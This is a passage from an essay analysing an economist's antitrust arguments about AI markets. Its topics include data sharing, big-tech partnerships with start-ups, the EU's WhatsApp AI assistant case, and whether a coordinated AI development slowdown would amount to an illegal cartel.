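If one company is far ahead, it doesn't need to discount much, since the laggard has little chance of winning. Shared data improves the laggard's product, so the leader has to compete harder. Hagiu and Wright therefore find that sharing helps consumers when one company is far enough ahead and hurts them when the rivals are close.

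Manne and Auer quote the full result in a footnote, but their main text mentions only that sharing may sometimes dampen competition in generative AI. This use of the result is awkward because they say in the same article that OpenAI was acquiring a "sizeable lead". If that lead reflected a better product, the model was a reason to consider sharing. The model would support their argument more in a market with several close rivals.

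The model supports their argument more strongly on privacy. Rules that slow down data collection can protect the incumbent, because a newcomer has more left to learn. This fits Watney and Auer's earlier worry about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They cited a study that found that concentration among companies supplying technology to websites rose 17% after the law took effect.

### Partnerships and the boundaries of the market

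In July 2024, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) made much of the same argument about data to the US Justice Department in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. They also defended partnerships between large technology companies and AI start-ups. Auer and Zúñiga (2024) had already addressed such partnerships in *AI Partnerships and Competition* in May, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was looking into them.

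The defence is mainly that these deals gave Amazon and Microsoft little control over the start-ups. Amazon reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, then worth $18.4 billion. That would be a stake of about 22% if all the money bought shares at that valuation, but Amazon reportedly got no board seat or special voting rights. Microsoft put $16 million into Mistral, a French start-up worth $2.1 billion, for a stake of less than 1%. It also hired two of the three founders of Inflection, another start-up, and paid $620 million for a non-exclusive right to sell access to Inflection's model. Manne and colleagues found no reports that any of these deals stopped a start-up from working with others.

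They also expect partnerships to increase competition. A start-up gets money quickly and can run its models on the partner's computers, so it has a better chance against the market leader. They suggest that OpenAI might be delighted if authorities cut off its rivals' funding.

This makes sense for Amazon and Anthropic, but less for Inflection, because a start-up that loses two of its founders will probably compete less, whoever owns its shares. Auer and his colleagues said in their comments that merger law didn't cover such hiring. Less than two months later, the CMA decided that the Inflection deal did count as a merger, but cleared it. The CMA took no action against the Amazon and Mistral deals either, so Auer and his colleagues were right about the outcomes.

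The section on partnerships also leaves out the most important one, between Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*, Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the boardroom crisis of late 2023, and the CMA then began to examine whether the partnership amounted to a merger. In 2025 the CMA decided that it did not. The omission also matters for the argument about data, because OpenAI beat Google with billions of dollars from Microsoft and the use of Microsoft's data centres. Its success supports the case for partnerships, but it is a poor example of a start-up succeeding without a tech giant's help.

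Critics worry that the start-ups' partners could impose restrictive terms once the start-ups depend on them. Wolters Kluwer's *Frenemies in the GenAI Playground?* compares the deals to app stores, where Apple and Google first attracted developers and later restricted them, for example by requiring them to use the companies' own payment systems. A contract without exclusivity today offers only limited protection against later restrictions. ICLE's *AI Partnerships and Competition*, a later white paper, acknowledges that companies often structure these deals to avoid the thresholds for merger review, but finds limited evidence of harm.

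The comments end with market definition, the step in which an authority decides which products compete. Manne and colleagues argue that there is no single "AI market". Chips, data, models and applications are different products, and some AI services compete with people or ordinary software. Suppose a company sells 70% of AI translation, but AI does only 30% of all translation. Its market share is 70% if customers would never go back to human translators and 21% if they readily would. An authority should ask who the customers are and whether AI has changed the product enough to create a separate market. In their example, adding AI to spell-checking might not change it enough.

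That is sensible, and it also applies to Auer's side. Visits to a list of AI tools can't show that OpenAI had a monopoly, but they can't show that it led a properly defined market either.

### Google catches up

The authorities were also worried about computing power. The FTC statement that Manne and Auer quote puts it first, but their reply is almost entirely about data. Stacey Dogan, an American law professor, argues that the computing power and data needed for the largest models create high barriers to entry. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives an idea of how scarce computing power is. In 2025, AI chips used 9% of the output of one of the most advanced production processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Forecasts put the figure at 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the biggest cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC that newcomers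 can't soon match.

The July 2024 comments answer this only in passing, noting that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are developing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. But these are the same incumbents the authorities are worried about.

Auer's argument is better supported for the models themselves, where Silicon Continent finds no comparable lock-in. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, also finds that data feedback loops seem largely absent and that business customers use several providers at once. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD describes foundation models as dynamic but sees structural risks elsewhere in the industry. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, however, Radsch (2026) considers data a central source of market power. She argues that the advantage comes from combining data across several markets and stages of AI development, which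 studies of a single product could easily miss.

Since 2024 Google, whose Gemini succeeded Bard, has recovered most of the ground it had lost with users. OpenAI gave its figure in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and PPC Land reported Google's in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026).

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 206.7 million unique visitors (ChatGPT) | 19.5 million unique visitors (Bard) |
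| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users (all products) | more than 1 billion monthly users (Gemini app) |

The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one week's total, so OpenAI's lead is probably larger than it looks, though still very unlikely to be near ten to one.

This can be read as evidence against Auer's argument. He used the start-ups' lead as evidence that incumbents had little advantage, and much of that lead over Google has gone. Google had money, computing power, data and several products with billions of users, and the Furman panel had suggested that such a company would do well. The user figures don't measure how much each of these helped Google narrow the gap.

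But Manne and Auer had written that the most significant competition for OpenAI might come from the incumbents, and had warned authorities not to stifle it. Google's recovery fits that prediction. It is also evidence against a strong data loop in chatbots, because it happened even though OpenAI had far more conversations to learn from in 2023. Meta's chats don't seem to have helped it much either. According to Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together had about 91% of usage in 2026, up from around 85% a year earlier. So usage is becoming more concentrated, but two of the three leaders come from companies that began as start-ups.

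Auer's co-author on the August 2024 post has since written a follow-up, Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, which finds that lasting market power and demonstrable harm "remain elusive". That seems right so far for chatbots. Distribution is a harder case because Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use Android or its search engine, without persuading them to install anything. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that large platforms are using their existing market power this way to get ahead in AI, while ICLE argues that authorities should judge such integration in context instead of reusing their approach to older platforms. It would help to know how many people with Gemini already on their phones still install ChatGPT.

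## How does he judge AI competition cases and plans to slow AI development?

In 2026 most AI competition cases were about distribution, and Auer's main objection to them is timing. He thinks authorities are forcing companies to change AI products before anybody has shown that the companies' conduct harms competition. In ICLE's *Act First, Learn Later*, a post from June 2026, he lists what authorities had just done, most of it within a week:

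| Authority | Company | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Meta | Ordered Meta on 9 June to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp |
| Italy | Meta | Closed its own WhatsApp case on 8 June and left the matter to the Commission |
| Turkey | Meta | Opened an investigation and gave Meta a month to admit rivals |
| Brazil | Meta | A court suspended the daily fine for keeping rivals out |
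| COMESA, a bloc of African states | Meta | Investigating |
| European Commission | Apple | Reportedly refused to exempt Apple from a DMA duty for 18 months; Apple is withholding new Siri AI features from the EU |
| UK's CMA | Google | Set rules on using publishers' content in AI search summaries |

Auer complains that nearly all of this came before any agency had proved harm in a final decision open to appeal. He writes that such measures "front-load the costs of being wrong".

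This complaint doesn't fit the Apple and Google cases well, because they rest on the DMA and its British counterpart, neither of which requires such proof. Auer may think the laws unwise, but the authorities were only applying them. The complaint fits the Meta cases better, because ordinary competition law usually requires proof first.

### The WhatsApp case

Companies connect their own software to WhatsApp through its Business API. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, which left only its own, Meta AI, as Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains. According to Mondaq, the European Commission thinks Meta has dominated consumer communication apps since at least January 2023 and may have abused that position by restricting rivals' access. The Commission's theory of harm is that Meta could use its strength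 in messaging to get ahead in AI assistants, a market it doesn't dominate.

The Commission opened its investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta a first set of charges in February. In March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission was not satisfied, and on 15 April it announced that it intended to restore the terms that applied before October (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). On 9 June it ordered Meta to give rivals free access until the investigation ends (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

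Auer had criticised the April step in ICLE's *Brussels’ AI Squeeze*. He argues that the case makes little sense for consumers, because generative AI is "intensely competitive" by almost any reasonable measure. In his view, the Commission is protecting competitors instead of consumers. He borrows the phrase "policy at war with itself" from the American judge Robert Bork, who used it to describe antitrust that shielded inefficient firms from better ones. He also accuses the Commission of first limiting how a platform can make money and then regulating what is left.

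He has a point about the market, since Meta AI is well behind the leading chatbots and people can install ChatGPT on the same phone as WhatsApp. Meta made a similar argument in Brazil, where it told the competition authority, CADE, that AI developers didn't depend on WhatsApp and that chatbots could overload its systems. But the Commission doesn't have to show that Meta already leads in AI. EU law is also stricter here than Auer's economic reasoning. In the 2025 Android Auto case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for outside developers, even if they could manage without it.

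Whether Meta should be able to charge a fee is a harder question. HODL FM's *EU Orders Meta to Restore WhatsApp Access* quotes Meta's complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use for free a service that many European businesses pay for. That does seem odd, but a fee can exclude a chatbot almost as well as a ban. Suppose Meta charged one cent a message. A shop would pay a cent to confirm an order, while an assistant that sends each user 30 replies a day would pay about $9 per user per month, for a service that most people expect to be free. Meta AI would pay nothing, or its fees would stay within Meta. A sensible compromise might be a fee that covers Meta's costs, but the Commission would then have to work out those costs.

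### Acting early or acting late

The Commission can issue an interim order if it finds an infringement at first sight and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The second condition matters most for error costs. Suppose the Commission sees a 40% chance that Meta's policy is harmful and needs three years to find out. Wrongly opening WhatsApp or wrongly leaving it closed would each cost society €10 million a year. An order to open it has an expected cost of €18 million (60% of €30 million), against €12 million for waiting (40% of €30 million), so the Commission should wait. If exclusion would also permanently drive out rivals, at a further cost of €40 million, the expected cost of waiting rises to €28 million (40% of €70 million) and the order costs less.

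So Auer's argument works if the rivals can recover. OpenAI and Google surely can, but small companies that found their users inside WhatsApp may not be able to. Two of these small companies, Luzia and Zapia, brought the complaint in Brazil.

William Baer, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argue that enforcement after the fact comes too late. Past European cases strongly support them. The European Commission opened its investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company in 2017. The Court of Justice did not uphold the fine until 2024, when a win would have been of very little use to a start-up excluded from the market in 2010.

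Interim orders are the traditional remedy for this, but the Commission has rarely used them. Its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first since 2001. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, therefore called the Commission's move against Meta a "landmark decision". Kirkwood, in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*, treats the case as a test of whether the Commission can revive the tool. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* also welcomes early action, on the grounds that the abuse was clear and the harm was continuing.

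But the Broadcom case also gives Auer some support. It ended a year later, when Broadcom promised to change its contracts, and the Commission never decided whether the company had broken the law. Something similar could happen with WhatsApp. The order against Meta has no fixed end date, so the company has a reason to settle even if it thinks it would win.

Courts can limit the damage, because companies don't have to wait for a final decision before a judge looks at the case. Meta said it would appeal against the Commission's order. In Brazil, a federal court suspended CADE's interim measure, reinstated it, and later suspended the daily fine of R$250,000 (about $50,000). ICLE's *Brazil, Bots, and the Price of Free* reports that the court sent the two sides into conciliation.

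### Does AI threaten the gatekeepers?

Auer's other reason for patience is that AI may weaken the big platforms without any help from regulators. He makes this case in "AI Is Picking the Locks on Europe's Gatekeeper Rules", a post from autumn 2026. He writes that large technology companies are spending a fortune to secure a future that regulators "seem to think" the companies already own. He points to Alphabet, Google's parent, whose shares had just fallen more than 12%, its worst one-day fall ever, as investors lost patience with the cost of AI.

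The fall is evidence that investors doubted the spending would pay off. It is weaker evidence that Google is losing users, since a company can keep its customers and still spend too much on them. And if competing costs this much, very few newcomers can afford it.

ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* describes a more specific threat from AI agents, which may change how people reach businesses. Lawmakers wrote the DMA with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. Somebody who asks an agent to book a hotel may never see a page of search results, so Google has less chance to favour its own hotel service. ICLE warns that the DMA could therefore soon be out of date, though it accepts that the older worries about the incumbents remain important.

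But an agent running on a phone may need to read messages, use the microphone or see the screen, and Apple and Google control that access. In the summer of 2026 the Commission adopted two decisions under the DMA, one on sharing search data and one on access to phone features. Auer objected that the Commission demanded audits and screening for anonymous search queries but would protect people's messages and screens with a checkbox. That concern is serious, but it doesn't follow that Google alone should decide which rival agents get access.

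The idea that AI threatens the platforms is also in tension with his view of the WhatsApp case. If independent assistants could draw people away from Meta's services, Meta has a strong motive to keep them out of WhatsApp, which makes the Commission's theory more plausible.

Auer's posts cover only part of what authorities are doing. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes investigations on both sides of the Atlantic into whether companies could monopolise key parts of the AI industry. The US FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, plans to scrutinise deals in which a company hires a start-up's team. Auer replied in a post subtitled "When Buying the Team Isn't Buying the Company".

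### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In it he argues for slowing AI development and offers a three-part plan for regulating the industry, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He reasons that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, which makes serious harm from AI more likely. He also wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot, reacted favourably.

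The idea had been around for some months. In an essay that Lawfare discussed in June, the Anthropic Institute considered future AI systems that design their own successors, and said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

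Auer replied within days in "Move Slow and Collude". He writes that under the plan, the leading AI developers would agree on how fast to proceed, which would make them a cartel under antitrust law.

This is largely right about a private agreement between the companies. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without examining their effects in each case. They judge most others by weighing harm against benefit. If the leading companies agreed to train weaker models than they otherwise would, the agreement would look a lot like a limit on output, because subscribers would get less for their money and couldn't switch to a rival with a stronger model.

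Safety is a weak defence in an American antitrust case. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow development would be making much the same argument. It would not help them that they were limiting research instead of sales. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled.

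Article 101 of the EU treaty explicitly forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

The same article, however, exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling the least efficient models. Buyers would pay more, but the Commission estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost.

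An AI pause would be much harder to justify this way, because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster as confidently as engineers can measure a washing machine's electricity use. The companies would also have to explain why a law couldn't achieve the same goal, and how much competition would remain if every leading developer joined. A narrow agreement, such as one not to release a model before it passes a shared safety test, would be much easier to justify than a general limit on the pace of development.

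American law also leaves room for cooperation short of a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. He worries that fear of antitrust cases may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because American courts protect petitions to the government. So Amodei can safely ask for a waiver, but the companies take a large risk if they agree on a pace before they get one.

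### The argument for coordinating anyway

Showing that an agreement would be illegal doesn't show that it would be bad. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who expect very rapid progress must put survival and human control first, and that some group will then have to choose a path collectively. He accepts reasons to worry about giving any group that power, but wants to work out the best way to do it.

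Price cartels and safety pacts have a similar structure, since each member gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. But a price cartel takes money from its customers, while a pause that prevented a disaster would mostly benefit people who aren't party to any sale. Those benefits are hard to count under the consumer welfare standard. Total surplus, the standard Auer prefers, could in principle include them, but in his thesis he uses it to weigh the gains of buyers and sellers.

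His reasoning about error costs also supports the case for allowing a pause, because he favours restraint where a mistake would be hard to undo. Wrongly allowing a one-year pause would delay better AI by a year, which could do great harm if it delayed new medicines. But if authorities wrongly forbid a pause and the danger is real, they may not get another chance to prevent a disaster. The right decision still depends on how likely the disaster is and whether a pause would prevent it, but Auer's comparison with a cartel leaves out the risk of wrongly forbidding one.

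Some of the plan's critics share his view of the companies but want much more regulation than he does. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an interest in an agreement that stops others from catching up, even if its fears are sincere. This is a good reason for an outside body to set and enforce any limit.

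Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could sustain such an agreement and notes that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. If Meta kept developing AI at full speed, customers could switch to it, so the agreement would harm competition less but also do less for safety.

Officials were less definite than Auer. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, Europe's top antitrust enforcer argued in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, but also raised the need to regulate them. A senior American official said enforcers would need to hear more about any safety collaboration before deciding whether it was a problem.

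On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, as a proposed class action by subscribers to the companies' chatbots. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Vanderpool (2026) reports that they rely largely on the employees' statement from July and on the public responses to Amodei from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 12 September, the day his essay appeared.

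An agreement would be difficult to prove. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on public statements. Amodei's remark about needing a waiver suggests that he didn't think he had a deal. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver helps the plaintiffs more. Even so, since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to contain facts that point to an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of one. The plaintiffs would also have to show that development slowed because of the agreement.

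### What should authorities measure?

It is hard to measure whether subscribers received a worse product than they should have, because a chatbot's price may stay at $20 a month while its quality changes. In spring 2026, Auer and two ICLE colleagues wrote about a user's complaint that Anthropic had reduced how much its coding assistant "thinks", and they reached three different conclusions.

Auer took up the wider problem in November with Thibault Schrepel, the editor of the *Network Law Review*. *Special Issue* (Schrepel and Auer, 2026) introduces a collection, prepared with ICLE, on what authorities and courts should measure in digital markets and how. It begins by pointing out that much already depends on such numbers. A company can count as dominant if its market share is above a threshold, and a concentration index can determine whether a merger gets a closer look.

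The usual index of market concentration is the sum of the companies' squared market shares. A market split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four companies scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the score rises to 3,400. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and takes the total above 1,800, as this one would.

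Market shares are easy to calculate once someone has chosen what to count. An AI company might have 60% of users, 30% of subscription revenue and 15% of the work that businesses give to AI models. EU courts generally presume dominance at 50%, so the company would be presumed dominant on the first measure but fall well below that threshold on the other two. Auer's own use of website visits to show OpenAI's lead had the same weakness, since another measure could have given a different result.

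In *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement*, Nachbar (2026) offers a way around part of the problem. He argues that authorities need to measure only how particular conduct changes competition, not the overall level of competition in a market. He writes that nobody needs a precise instrument to know that a hole in a rain barrel will let out water. Authorities do still have to show that the conduct caused the effect.

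Authorities in Italy, Brazil, Turkey and the EU intervened in the WhatsApp dispute at different times, so researchers could usefully compare how many people used rival assistants before and after each order. They could also check whether users who lost those assistants on WhatsApp switched to Meta AI or simply opened another app. If most opened another app, Auer would have much better evidence that the orders were unnecessary.
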